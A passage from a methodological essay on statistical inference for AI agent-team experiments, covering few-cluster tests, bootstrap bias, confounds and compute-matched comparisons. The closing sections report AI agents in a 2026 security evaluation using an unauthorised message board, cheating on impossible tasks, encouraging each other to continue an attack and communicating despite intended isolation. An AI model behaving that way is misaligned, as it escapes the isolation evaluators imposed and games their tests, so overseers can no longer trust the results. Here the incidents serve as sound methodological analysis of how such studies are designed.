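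| GLM-4.7-Flash | 8 and 5 | +0.11 (p = 0.81) | +0.30 (p = 0.48) |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 3 and 3 | +3.17 | +3.08 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 3 and 3 | +0.94 | +1.21 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 and 3 | +0.29 | −0.04 |

The effect ranges from zero to more than three times that of the main study. Two rows provide little evidence about interaction. GLM-4.7-Flash answered the questionnaire almost at random: its answers drifted by an average of 4.85 when it got an identical prompt twice, compared with 5.67 for random answers. For DeepSeek-V3, the run records list one model version for the talking runs and another for the silent ones, so the comparison may mix two models.

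The first five models the researchers compared this way, with three runs per condition, all had a positive difference averaged over the two scenarios. A sign test on five out of five gives a one-sided p-value of 1/32, or 0.031. Without DeepSeek-V3, the result would be four out of four, with a p-value of 0.0625. Unlike the other tests in the paper, this one treats each model as one observation, which suits a claim about models in general. But the researchers picked the models by hand, and two of the nine come from the Qwen family and two from DeepSeek.

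An earlier comparison on the same five models also counted agents rather than runs. It compared talking agents that had briefs with silent agents that had none, and five of its ten results were significant. If it had counted runs, none of the ten could have reached significance at the 5% level, because each condition had only three runs.

### Reading the study under each view

People who count each team once would have chosen to analyse the main comparison by run before seeing any scores, because each run had a single condition and the talking agents shared a history. The low ICCs don't change that choice. They can also cite the private-brief result, which would have been published as a comparison of 40 agents with 24 when it rested on five runs against three. But they can't cite the main contrast as proof of their rule, because they would have applied the rule whatever the result.

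On the main comparison, counting agents would have made the standard error only 5% to 11% too small, which those who prefer to model the dependence can cite in their favour. But the analyst could not have known this about these eight-agent runs in advance, and in three of the four cases the upper limit on the ICC was between 0.36 and 0.69, too high to pool agents with any confidence. Billot and colleagues consider an analysis of cluster averages particularly suitable with so few runs. A modeller could get more from the study by estimating the ICC jointly from all the models' runs, which would give later studies a better starting value than any single condition does.

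On the third view, the number of units depends on the conclusion being drawn, and Abadie and colleagues would not take an ICC near zero as settling that number. The 13 runs per scenario support a claim about new runs of that scenario with Qwen3-122B. A claim about discussion topics rests on only two units. Their close agreement in the main study may be luck, since with Llama-4-Scout the difference between talking and silent agents was twice as large for one topic as for the other. The drift results come from questionnaires, so they provide no units for claims about what agents do, and Zheng and colleagues leave the effect on behaviour and capability to future work.

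## What three, five or ten teams can show

Suppose a laboratory wants to know whether a shared library of saved solutions helps agents fix a very hard bug. It sets up six teams of 20 agents and gives the library to three teams picked at random. Agents in every team can message their teammates. In the teams with the library, 18, 2 and 1 agents fix the bug, compared with 0, 1 and 0 in the teams without it. The pass rates are 35% and 1.7%, a difference of 33 percentage points.

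Three common analyses of these scores give very different answers:

| Analysis | Sample size | 95% interval for the difference, in points | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled attempts | 60 and 60 | 21 to 46 | 0.000002 |
| Welch's t-test on team averages | 3 and 3 | −85 to 151 | 0.35 |
| Exact permutation test | 3 and 3 | No limits | 0.20 |

The best team supplied 18 of the study's 22 passes. Pooling counts those 18 separately, although they may all come from one discovery that spread through the library. Without that team, the pass rates are 7.5% and 1.7%, a difference of only about 6 points.

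Welch's t-test compares team averages without assuming that the two conditions vary equally. The pass rates have a standard deviation of 47.7 points with the library and 2.9 points without it, so the standard error of the difference is

√(47.7²/3 + 2.9²/3) ≈ 27.6 points

Nearly all of this comes from three scores, which leaves about two degrees of freedom, so the interval extends 4.27 standard errors either way instead of 1.96. Three scores also give a very imprecise estimate of how much teams vary in general. Even if team averages follow a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for their true standard deviation runs from half the observed value to more than six times it.

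The resulting interval is 236 points wide, although differences between pass rates can only run from −100 to 100. The t-test doesn't account for those limits. It also extends the interval equally in both directions, which makes little sense here because the library can hardly lower the pass rate by 85 points if teams without it almost never pass. The interval is best read as a sign that three scores this uneven cannot give a precise estimate of the average.

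The permutation test assumes that the library had no effect on any team. Each team would then have got the same score in either condition, and only the random choice of teams determined how the scores were grouped. There are 20 ways to choose three teams out of six. The laboratory's choice put 21 passes in the library condition, and exchanging the two teams that scored 1 would leave that total unchanged. Swapping the library and non-library groups in each of these two cases gives a 33-point difference in the opposite direction. Four of the 20 choices therefore give a difference at least as large as the one observed, so p = 0.20.

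The outlying team affects the two team-level tests differently. If it had scored 3 instead of 18, the difference would have shrunk from 33 points to 8, but Welch's p-value would have fallen from 0.35 to about 0.08, because the outlier increases the standard error by a larger factor than the difference. Under Welch's test, three modest successes can therefore be better evidence about the average than one large success and two near-failures. The permutation p-value would still be 0.20.

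### The smallest p-value a study can reach

If every agent with the library had fixed the bug and no agent without it had, the permutation test would still give p = 0.10. One of the 20 choices produces that result and another produces its reverse, which is equally extreme, so the p-value is 2/20. With k teams in each condition, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2 divided by the number of ways to choose k teams out of 2k.

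In a paired study, the laboratory matches teams in advance, for example by task, and tosses a coin to decide which team in each pair gets the treatment. The tosses for k pairs have 2ᵏ possible outcomes, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/2ᵏ.

| Design | Possible assignments | Smallest two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 teams against 3 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 4 against 4 | 70 | 0.029 |
| 5 against 5 | 252 | 0.008 |
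| 10 against 10 | 184,756 | 0.00001 |
| 3 pairs | 8 | 0.25 |
| 5 pairs | 32 | 0.0625 |
| 6 pairs | 64 | 0.031 |
| 10 pairs | 1,024 | 0.002 |

Ten teams can therefore reach significance at the 5% level if the laboratory assigns them freely, but not if it arranges them in five pairs. With four teams against four, only the most extreme split is significant, so one treated team that does badly usually prevents significance. When the groups differ in size, swapping them does not produce a second, equally extreme split, so the clone experiment's eight runs against five could reach a p-value of 1/1,287.

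These limits also explain why the permutation test gave no interval. An analyst can build a 95% confidence interval by testing every possible effect size at the 5% level and keeping those the test does not reject. With three teams against three, the test can never reject any of them, so the interval contains every value.

A t-test can give a p-value below these limits. If the library teams had scored 18, 17 and 16, Welch's test would give p ≈ 0.0001 and the permutation test 0.10. The smaller p-value depends on the assumption that team averages follow a normal distribution, and three scores per condition are too few to check it. The assumption is especially doubtful for teams that share solutions, since most of them may end up near 0% or 100%.

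MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, warn against the common belief that the permutation test is always exact. It can mislead if researchers did not assign the treatment at random, or if the treated groups differ systematically from the others, for instance in size. Some analysts also leave the actual assignment out of the count, which would lower the library study's p-value from 4/20, or 0.20, to 3/19, or about 0.16. Including it is more conservative and seems to be more common. MacKinnon and colleagues also describe a reanalysis of 53 published economics papers, in which many estimates that researchers had reported as significant were no longer significant under permutation tests.

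Adding teams removes the limit on p-values long before it makes estimates precise. Nixon and colleagues had nine student teams with one kind of AI teammate and eight with the other, so there were 24,310 possible ways to assign the teams. They tried 10,000 random relabellings of the teams. Students rated the challenging teammate as more helpful by 1.57 standard deviations, with p < 0.001, but the confidence interval ran from 0.48 to 2.66, so the effect could be anywhere from moderate to very large. For students' use of social language, the difference was 0.81 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.18 to 1.81.

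### Yes-or-no outcomes

Sometimes each team gives a single yes or no, such as whether anybody on it exploited the grader. The analyst can then use exact binomial limits, named after Clopper and Pearson. The upper limit is the highest true rate at which a count as low as the observed one would still occur 2.5% of the time, and the lower limit follows the same rule for a count as high as the observed one. If none of n teams did it, the upper limit is

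1 − 0.025^(1/n)

With no exploits in three teams, the upper limit of the two-sided 95% interval is 71%. The limit of 63% given earlier is one-sided, so it puts the whole 5% error on one side instead of 2.5% on each. No exploits in five teams is compatible with a true rate of up to 52%, and no exploits in ten with a rate of up to 31%. In the library study, a laboratory might call a team successful if at least half its agents fix the bug. One of the three library teams succeeded by this definition, so the interval for the true success rate of such teams runs from 0.8% to 91%.

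Tom's Hardware's *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to ‘build a thriving civilization’* reports a 2026 test in which teams of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol agents played teams of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 agents at the strategy game Mindustry and won six of seven games. Each game counts as one unit because one team's win is the other's loss. The exact 95% confidence interval for GPT-6.1 Sol's long-run share of wins runs from 42% to 99.6%.

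The sign test gives the matching p-value. If the two models were equally good, each game would be a coin toss, and a result of 6–1 or 7–0 in either direction would have probability 2 × (7 + 1)/2⁷ = 0.125. Only a 7–0 result would have been significant at the 5% level.

The same researchers told a team of 50 GPT-6.1 Sol agents to build a thriving civilization in three hours. The colony spent much of its time on bureaucracy and never thrived. The Tom's Hardware headline refers to 50-agent "teams" failing, but Berliner Zeitung's *50 KIs sollten eine Zivilisation gründen* points out that there was only one run. Although the agents exchanged about 5,900 messages, the sample is a single failure, which is compatible with a true success rate of up to 97.5%.

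The usual formula for a proportion's confidence interval performs badly with so few results. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested it on simulated evaluations with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. They drew each model's true pass rate uniformly from 0% to 100%. Under that assumption, half of all three-question samples contain only passes or only failures. The interval then has zero width, so a nominal 95% interval contains the true rate at most about half the time. With 100 questions, the interval contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, still short of 95%.

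For independent yes-or-no results, Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson's interval, an approximation that stays between 0% and 100%, or a Bayesian interval that starts by treating every true rate as equally likely. They consider the Clopper–Pearson limits wider than necessary. The table compares the four methods, in percent:

| Result | Usual formula | Clopper–Pearson | Wilson | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
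| 0 of 3 teams | 0 to 0 | 0 to 71 | 0 to 56 | 1 to 60 |
| 0 of 5 teams | 0 to 0 | 0 to 52 | 0 to 43 | 0 to 46 |
| 0 of 10 teams | 0 to 0 | 0 to 31 | 0 to 28 | 0 to 28 |
| 6 of 7 games | 60 to 112 | 42 to 99.6 | 49 to 97 | 47 to 97 |

Clopper–Pearson limits contain the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is, so they suit a claim that some behaviour is rare. The other two intervals are narrower because they are designed to contain the true rate about 95% of the time on average over many possible rates. With data from only three teams, most teams could still show the behaviour under any of these intervals.

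### Why robust errors and the bootstrap are too narrow

The basic cluster-robust formula gives standard errors that are too small when there are few teams. Each team pulls its condition's average towards itself, which makes its own departure from that average too small. With three equal teams per condition, the estimated variance is on average two thirds of the correct one. In the library study, the formula gives a standard error of 22.5 points instead of 27.6.

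Many analysts also keep the cut-off of 1.96 without adjusting for the lost degrees of freedom. The table gives the false positive rate of a nominal 5% test, assuming team averages are normally distributed with equal variance in both conditions.

| Teams per condition | Uncorrected standard error, cut-off 1.96 | Corrected standard error, cut-off 1.96 | Corrected standard error, cut-off from the t-test |
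|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18% | 12% | 5% |
| 5 | 12% | 9% | 5% |
| 10 | 8% | 7% | 5% |

If nearly all the variation comes from one condition, as in the library study, the 18% rises to 25%. The worst case is a study with a single treated team. That team's score is then the average for its condition, so its departure from the average is zero and the formula includes none of its chance variation. According to MacKinnon and colleagues, the standard error can then easily be too small by a factor of five or more, and adding control teams does not help. They also reject any general rule about how many groups are enough, since 20 may be enough in favourable cases and even 200 may be too few in unfavourable ones.

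The cluster bootstrap, which here resamples whole teams within each condition, has the same bias. Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, calls it narrowness bias. With n teams in a condition, the bootstrap standard error of their average is too small by a factor of √((n − 1)/n), because the method treats the observed teams as the whole population. For three teams, the factor is again 0.82 and the standard error 22.5 points. Drawing more bootstrap samples does not remove the bias.

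The bootstrap's interval for the library study is even more misleading than its standard error. The worst library team and the best control team both scored 1, so no resample can produce a negative difference. The middle 95% of the resampled differences run from 3 to 88 points, which seems to show that the library helps. But the resamples cannot include a library team that scores 0 or a control team that scores 5, though both could easily occur if the study were repeated.

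Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, used real evaluation results to measure how often 95% intervals fail when tasks come from few sources. One test used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 software repositories. Qiu repeatedly drew 40 tasks and checked whether the interval contained the system's score on all 500. When the tasks came from eight repositories, the interval from a bootstrap over repositories contained that score 91% of the time. This fell to 82% with four repositories and 53% with two. With one repository, the interval never contained the score, because every resample was the same repository.

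Qiu drew 100 problems from 50, 20 or 10 templates in GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems with many variants of each template. Intervals from a bootstrap over templates succeeded 97%, 93% and 85% of the time, compared with 92%, 69% and 51% for intervals that treated all 100 problems as independent. Resampling whole groups therefore improves on pooling, but ten groups are too few for it, particularly when the analyst has to resample separately within three difficulty levels, as Qiu did.

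### Corrected standard errors

Bell and McCaffrey proposed a correction in 2002 that enlarges each group's departures from the average, because each group pulls the average toward itself. With three equal teams per condition, the correction multiplies each departure by √(3/2), which restores the standard error of 27.6 points. They also calculated the degrees of freedom from the design, assuming that all observations vary equally and independently. Imbens and Kolesár (2016) proposed a similar calculation that allows for an equal correlation among members of a group. With two treated teams and ten control teams, all of equal size, either calculation gives about 1.4 degrees of freedom, far below the 11 that many programs would use.

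MacKinnon and colleagues generally prefer the jackknife, which recalculates the result leaving out one group at a time. In the library study, the difference is 33.3 points with every team included. It falls to 6 points without the library team that had 18 passes, and rises to 46 or 48 without the one that had 2 or 1. Leaving out a control team gives 32.5 or 35, depending on the team. The standard error is the square root of 5/6 of the sum of the squared changes from 33.3, which is 30.8 points. The calculation also shows how much the result depends on a single team.

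| Method | Standard error, in points | Degrees of freedom | 95% interval, in points | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster-robust, uncorrected | 22.5 | None used | −11 to 77 | 0.14 |
| Bell–McCaffrey or Imbens–Kolesár | 27.6 | 4 | −43 to 110 | 0.29 |
| Jackknife | 30.8 | 5 | −46 to 113 | 0.33 |
| Welch | 27.6 | 2.01 | −85 to 151 | 0.35 |

Bell–McCaffrey and Welch give the same standard error here, but Welch's interval is much wider. Bell–McCaffrey assumes equal variances when calculating degrees of freedom, which gives four, while Welch uses the observed variances, and the library teams' variance is 273 times that of the others. If only one condition varies and its team averages are normally distributed, a nominal 5% test has a false-positive rate of about 11% with Bell–McCaffrey and about 10% with the jackknife. This matters for agent teams because a treatment that lets solutions spread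 is likely to increase both the average and the variance between teams.

The jackknife is more dependable when groups differ in size. *Cluster-Robust Inference* describes data in which one group contains almost 53% of the observations. All the robust tests gave too many false positives on such data, but the jackknife gave far fewer than the others. *Fast and Reliable Jackknife and Bootstrap Methods for Cluster-Robust Inference* (2023) also finds that jackknife methods are remarkably robust to differences in group size, and confirms that ordinary robust tests fail badly when either condition has few groups.

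### The wild cluster bootstrap

Cameron, Gelbach and Miller (2008), in *Bootstrap-Based Improvements for Inference with Clustered Errors*, studied methods for data with few groups, including the wild cluster bootstrap, which economists now use widely. It keeps every team and changes the signs of their departures instead. For the library study, the calculation has four steps:

1. Assume that the library has no effect. The average is then 22/6, or 3.7 passes per team, and the teams depart from it by 14.3, −1.7 and −2.7 with the library and by −3.7, −2.7 and −3.7 without it.
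2. Toss a coin for each team, and on tails reverse the sign of its departure. Six teams give 2⁶ = 64 possible data sets.
3. Calculate the difference between the conditions in each data set and divide it by its cluster-robust standard error.
4. Count the data sets in which this ratio is at least as large, in either direction, as in the real data. There are 16, so p = 16/64 = 0.25.

Cameron and colleagues studied data with 5 to 30 groups. In their simulations, standard methods rejected a true hypothesis 10% of the time at a nominal 5%, and bootstrap methods could bring the rate down to 5%. Canay, Santos and Shaikh (2021), in *The Wild Bootstrap with a “Small” Number of “Large” Clusters*, later worked out when the wild bootstrap is valid for a small, fixed number of groups. If each group is large and the explanatory variables have a similar distribution in all of them, the false-positive rate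 of the usual version exceeds the nominal one by at most 2^(1 − q) for q groups. This limit is 3.1 percentage points for six groups and 0.8 for eight.

The table gives false-positive rates from their simulations of groups that differ from one another, for a nominal 10% test with 50 observations per group.

| Simulated data | 4 groups | 5 groups | 6 groups | 8 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar groups, separate baseline for each | 7.4% | 10.4% | 9.5% | 9.8% |
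| Dissimilar groups, separate baseline for each | 13.0% | 16.3% | 14.6% | 10.9% |
| Dissimilar groups, common baseline | 15.2% | 22.7% | 17.2% | 12.8% |

An analyst can estimate a separate baseline for each team only if agents within the team get different treatments. When whole teams get the library, the analyst cannot separate a team's baseline from the library's effect. Canay and colleagues note that their conditions are hard to meet in such designs, so their guarantee does not cover the library study. *Randomization Inference* (2024), a survey of the theory, describes the similarity conditions as rather restrictive and reports no other known analysis of the method for a small, fixed number of groups.

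MacKinnon and colleagues report that with very few treated groups, the wild cluster bootstrap often errs in the opposite direction and finds too few effects. With one treated group, it may find almost none. This happens because a large real difference also enlarges the artificial differences it is compared with. MacKinnon and colleagues advise taking particular care and comparing several methods when a study has 12 or fewer groups in total or six or fewer in either condition. Studies with three or five teams per condition meet both criteria.

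### One estimate per team

Ibragimov and Müller (2010) proposed estimating the effect separately in each group and applying an ordinary t-test to the estimates. The earlier example with gains of 30, 10 and −10 points used this method, which was possible because half the agents on each team got the better instructions.

The method does not work when whole teams get the treatment, because no team then has both treated and untreated agents. Ibragimov and Müller later suggested merging groups until each contains both. Pairing every library team with a control team would leave three differences. The interval runs from −89 to 155 points if the library team with 2 passes is paired with the control team that scored 1, and from −78 to 145 if the library team with 18 passes is paired with that control team instead. Because the interval depends on the pairing, the laboratory has to fix the pairs before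 it sees the scores.

Large teams do not guarantee that the estimates are close to normal. The theory behind the method requires dependence within a group to fade as the group grows, so that averages over many members are close to normal. MacKinnon and colleagues point out that even the random-intercept model violates this requirement, because the random effect shared by a group's members never averages out.

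### Bayesian models and borrowed information

A Bayesian model needs no cut-off for small samples, but it does need a prior for how much teams vary. Bowyer and colleagues tested a model for grouped questions that, like the GAIA analysis described earlier, draws each group's pass rate from a beta distribution. Of the methods they tested on such data, including the clustered standard error, only this model produced intervals with the right coverage at every sample size. However, they generated the data from the model's own priors, so it was bound to do well on average. When they simulated data from other distributions, the coverage of their Bayesian methods was generally at least as high as that of the usual formulas.

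The model's parameter d controls how similar the groups are, and the ICC is 1/(1 + d). Their prior for d implies a 63% chance that the ICC is above 0.5 and about a 1 in 8,000 chance that it is below 0.1. The narrow prior from the UK AI Security Institute's examples makes it nearly certain that the ICC is below about 0.01. Neither prior was meant for agent teams, but a laboratory that copied its statistical model from published code might use either.

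The choice would change the conclusion of the library study. The beta model, with an even prior on each condition's pass rate, gives a 95% interval for the library's effect of about 15 to 45 points when the ICC is held at 0.01. When the ICC is held at 0.5, the interval is about −12 to 63 points, and the probability that the library helps is about 92%. Checking the model's fit would show that scores of 18, 2 and 1 are too uneven for an ICC of 0.01. But they fit an ICC of 0.3 or 0.6 almost as well as 0.5, and within that range the prior largely determines the width of the interval. The control teams' scores of 0, 1 and 0 provide almost no information about the ICC.

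An analyst can instead borrow the ICC from earlier results. Qiu did this and multiplied the ordinary margin of error by the square root of the design effect. For SWE-bench Verified, Qiu estimated an ICC of 0.037 from ten randomly chosen systems that others had already tested on all 500 tasks. The corrected intervals contained the true score 94% to 95% of the time, even when all 40 tasks came from one repository, where the bootstrap had always failed. For GSM-Symbolic, the ICC was 0.74, and the corrected intervals contained the true score 93% to 98% of the time.

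The correction worked less well for a different score on GSM-Symbolic, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts at a problem succeeds. The corrected intervals contained the true value 85% of the time with 20 templates and 76% with ten. The ICC estimated from the earlier data was much less certain for this score, ranging from 0 to 0.61 depending on which questions Qiu used. Whether anyone on a team finds a solution is a similar outcome, so an ICC taken from ordinary pass rates may not suit it.

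In the library study, the pooled difference of 33 points would remain significant at any known ICC below about 0.32. The three library teams' scores give an estimate of 0.74, with a rough 95% interval from 0.40 to 0.99. A laboratory that used a borrowed ICC to support the pooled result would therefore have to explain why these three teams varied so much more than that ICC implies.

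## Explanations that a handful of teams cannot rule out

Suppose the study of the shared library had given a cleaner result, with all three library teams far ahead of the other three. Those six numbers could come from the library, which is the obvious explanation, or from a lucky early find, a slow server or a discarded run. No test on the numbers can distinguish these causes, so the laboratory has to check its logs and schedule, and sometimes run extra controls.

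### An early accident that the team amplified

In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) built a website where 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. They showed a random fifth of the participants only the band and song names, and divided the rest at random among eight "worlds", where people also saw how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. Every world started with no downloads. The researchers ran the experiment twice with different people, with about 700 participants in each world each time. The first experiment showed the songs in random order, while the second sorted them by downloads, which made the counts harder to ignore.

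The worlds ended up with different hits. Salganik and colleagues compared each song's share of downloads between all 28 pairs of worlds. To see how much two groups of 700 would differ by chance, they repeatedly split the people who had chosen alone into random halves. The worlds differed more than the halves did, and the gap was larger in the second experiment. Songs that people liked best when choosing alone rarely did very badly, and the least liked rarely did very well, but almost any other result was possible. Someone watching only one world would have seen 700 people apparently agree on which songs were good.

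Agents can settle quickly on an early favourite. Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, asked a team of four agents to write the smallest program they could that recognises handwritten digits. One agent found a promising design, and the other three adopted it within ten minutes. All four then refined the same idea, so their agreement on it did not amount to four separate confirmations.

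Tracing an idea back to its first occurrence shows how much of a result depends on one event. In another task from the same study, packing irregular shapes into a small rectangle, a team of three agents scored 0.945, above the previous record of 0.894. One agent had proposed placing each piece where it touched the most occupied cells, but its program was too slow to help. A second agent rebuilt the method from the first agent's message and made it fast enough to try every orientation of each piece. Other teams had considered the same search but kept running into the time limit, so the rare event was writing a fast enough program rather than having the idea.

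Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012) reanalysed the music data in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* and concluded that other people's choices affected which songs participants tried, but not whether they downloaded a song after hearing it. In an agent team, one method might likewise account for most of the successes only because most agents tried it. Using the logs to divide each method's successes by the number of agents that tried it would show whether this happened.

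The other check is to leave out one team at a time. In the library study, leaving out one team removed most of the difference. Some results pass this check easily. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran ten teams of ten agents and about 100 solo agents on each of 12 tasks. On one task, writing a mathematical proof that a computer can check, the teams averaged 23.2 points out of 100 and the solo agents averaged 3.5. The best team scored 54.8, and without it the teams' average is 19.7, still more than five times the solo agents' average.

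The comparison of best scores on that task doesn't depend on one team either. Wang and colleagues report that the best of eight randomly chosen teams scores 52.0 on average. Eight teams out of ten include the top team 80% of the time. The best score in the other 20% of cases must then average about 41, so at least one other team scored about 41 or more, compared with 19.0 for the best solo agent.

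Leaving out single teams cannot expose an accident that affected several teams at once.

### Something else that a whole team shared

Teams differ in when they ran, on which machines, with which version of the model and on which tasks. Any of these differences can be mistaken for an effect of the condition. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), the same model attempted the same programming tasks under different limits on memory and processing power. Its success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limits than with the strictest ones. Pass rates also seemed to vary with the time of day, though Anthropic had not measured this formally.

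The model service can also change during a study. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), three bugs intermittently made Claude's answers worse between August and early September 2025. A laboratory that ran its messaging teams in July and its silent teams in August could have mistaken the bugs' effect for a benefit of messaging. The clone experiment had a similar problem, because its talking and silent runs with DeepSeek-V3 may have used different versions of the model.

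Interleaving the conditions removes most of the bias from a steady drift. Suppose a laboratory runs one team a day for six days, messaging has no effect, and the pass rate falls by 2 points a day. If the three messaging teams go first, they will appear to be 6 points better. If the conditions alternate, starting with messaging, the false difference is 2 points. If a messaging team and a silent team start together each time, the false difference disappears, unless the two teams compete for the same server and one slows the other down. A laboratory that has already run its teams in blocks can still look for drift within each condition, but with three teams per condition it can detect only a large drift.

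Similar behavior that comes from a shared model can also be mistaken for influence between agents. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 30 agents that started building a computer game at the same time. Eighteen of them gave their branch of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". Anthropic attributes this to the agents having the same model and nearly the same context, rather than to copying. In a writing exercise, agents in several separate runs chose the same title for their first story. Comparing agents on the same team with agents on different teams, or with a no-interaction control, separates this similarity from the effects of communication.

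The mix of tasks matters most when teams choose their own work. In another Anthropic experiment, a team of 45 communicating agents found 266 software vulnerabilities using 27 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write), or about ten per million tokens. Independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million, or about three per million. But Anthropic had told the independent agents to search only the core code of each project, and the team found about half of its vulnerabilities elsewhere. Within the core code, the team found about five per million tokens, which Anthropic considers comparable to the independent agents' rate.

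### More computation, not teamwork

Teams usually use more computation than the single agents they are compared with. In Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026), OpenAI's GPT 6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 each built 50 web applications, alone and in teams, at medium and maximum reasoning effort. Teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much as single agents. Only one of the four differences in score was statistically significant, that of GPT 6 Sol at medium effort, which scored 84.9% as a team and 77.6% alone (p = 0.005).

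That team cost $3.07 per application, compared with $1.22 for the single agent. At maximum effort, a single agent cost $4.82 and scored 89%. If the single agent's score rises linearly with cost, it would reach about 83.5% at $3.07, leaving the team an advantage of about 1.4 points instead of 7.3. If each extra dollar brings a smaller gain than the last, even that advantage could disappear. Vals AI also ran each setup only once, so a problem that affected a whole batch of 50 applications could look like an effect of the setup.

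Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave single agents and teams the same maximum number of "thinking" tokens, which models use for reasoning before they answer. They used questions that require combining several facts, and tested four models with five team designs:

- Sequential: a planner splits the question into steps, and one agent after another works on them.
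- Subtasks: agents work on separate parts at the same time.
- Roles: two agents try to solve the whole question, a third collects facts and a fourth looks for pitfalls.
- Debate: two agents answer and then criticise each other.
- Ensemble: agents answer independently and a judge picks one answer.

In the first four designs, a final agent combines the results. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the four models and two sets of questions.

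| Thinking budget, in tokens | Single agent | Sequential | Subtasks | Roles | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 32.2 | 36.3 | 37.0 | 28.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 34.2 | 36.5 | 38.0 | 31.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 36.9 | 38.1 | 38.8 | 33.3 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 38.9 | 38.3 | 39.8 | 40.3 | 37.2 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 38.6 | 39.6 | 41.7 | 42.0 | 41.1 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 39.9 | 42.3 | 42.0 | 42.0 |

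From 500 tokens upwards, the single agent had the highest average, though it led the best team design by only 0.3 points at 10,000 tokens. Most team designs did better than the single agent at 100 tokens, but Tran and Kiela point out that this budget is too small for useful reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro also did better with debate than as a single agent on the harder set of questions, by 47.0% to 41.9% at 5,000 tokens. Sequential teams beat the single agent when the researchers replaced 70% of the words in the context with random ones.

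Tran and Kiela explain the general pattern with a theorem from information theory. Let C be everything a single agent can read, M the messages that agents on a team pass on, and Y the correct answer. Since the agents write M on the basis of C, the messages cannot contain more information about the answer than C does:

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

An ideal reader of C would therefore do at least as well as an ideal reader of M. But real models can lose track of a long or corrupted context, and a team that filters the context may then do better. The theorem also doesn't cover what agents learn during a task by running programs or trying things out.

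Comparisons at unequal budgets can still be informative. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) proposes crediting teamwork with a gain only if the team beats a system that used at least as many resources. Conversely, the gain is ruled out if a system did at least as well as the team with no more resources. GPT 6 Sol's medium-effort team fits neither case, because it beat the cheaper single agent and lost to the more expensive one. Claude Opus 5.5's medium-effort team fits the second case, since it scored 91.2% for $9.10 while the single agent scored 91.5% for $4.08. However, the confidence interval for that difference runs from −3.2 to +2.5 points, so a small gain remains possible.

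Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also audited nine published studies. In 123 comparisons, the team had beaten a single agent that answered once. The advantage disappeared in 53 of these when the single agent could answer several times and combine the results, such as by majority vote. In one of the nine studies, for example, five agents debated their answers. A single answer was right 67.0% of the time on average and the debate's answer 71.5%, but a majority vote on the five agents' answers from before the debate was right 74.7% of the time.

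Extra computation does not explain every advantage, though. Wang and colleagues found that one team of ten agents beat the best of ten solo agents on 8 of 12 tasks when all the agents worked for the same time. Park, Kontonis and colleagues tested teams of five on games whose rules the agents had to discover. On one game, the teams won in 65% of trials. Five independent agents never won, and a single agent with five times the usual number of moves succeeded no more than 10% of the time on any level. When five agents had to share the number of moves usually given to one, the team did worse than the single agent. The researchers chose to vary the number of moves on this game because communication helped there, so the team's advantage is probably larger than usual.

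In these tasks, a scorer shows agents during the run whether an idea worked, so they can safely build on a teammate's success. Park, Kontonis and colleagues found that teams had no advantage over independent attempts on a set of command-line tasks where such feedback was less reliable. Even with feedback, a laboratory has to check whether budget explains the team's advantage on its own task. It can give the team's whole budget to agents that do not communicate, or at least match the team's number of model calls, as in the clone experiment's solo control.

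### Agents that choose to join

When agents can choose whether to use a shared channel, those that use it may already have differed from those that don't. In July 2026, OpenAI agents used an unauthorised message board during a security evaluation, and some cited other agents' behaviour as a reason to continue an attack. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026), Will Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation argues that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already exploring how to cheat. The messages may therefore have changed their behaviour less than it seems.

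METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) supports this. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that the agents that looked for ways to cheat had usually received an impossible task. It analysed only agents that had used the board, so it could not compare them with agents that had not.

The bias can be large. Suppose 20 of 100 agents have impossible tasks, and those agents cheat 60% of the time and the others 5%, regardless of what they read. If 15 of the agents with impossible tasks and 5 of the others join a channel, the expected cheating rate is 46% among the agents that joined and 8% among the rest. The difference is 38 points even though the channel has no effect.

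Comparing only agents with the same kind of task would remove the difference here, but the laboratory may not know every way the agents differ. It is safer to choose at random which teams get a channel and compare all the agents on those teams, including those that never used it, with all the agents on the other teams. Including the agents that didn't use the channel makes real effects harder to detect. If one agent in five joins and the channel raises cheating among those agents by 30 points, the team's average rises by only 6 points.

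### Leaks between teams

According to METR, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another were communicating during that evaluation in July 2026. Like the agents that shared the German wiki, they count as one team. The count of independent units can therefore fall after a study has finished, and a laboratory has to verify that its agents are isolated.

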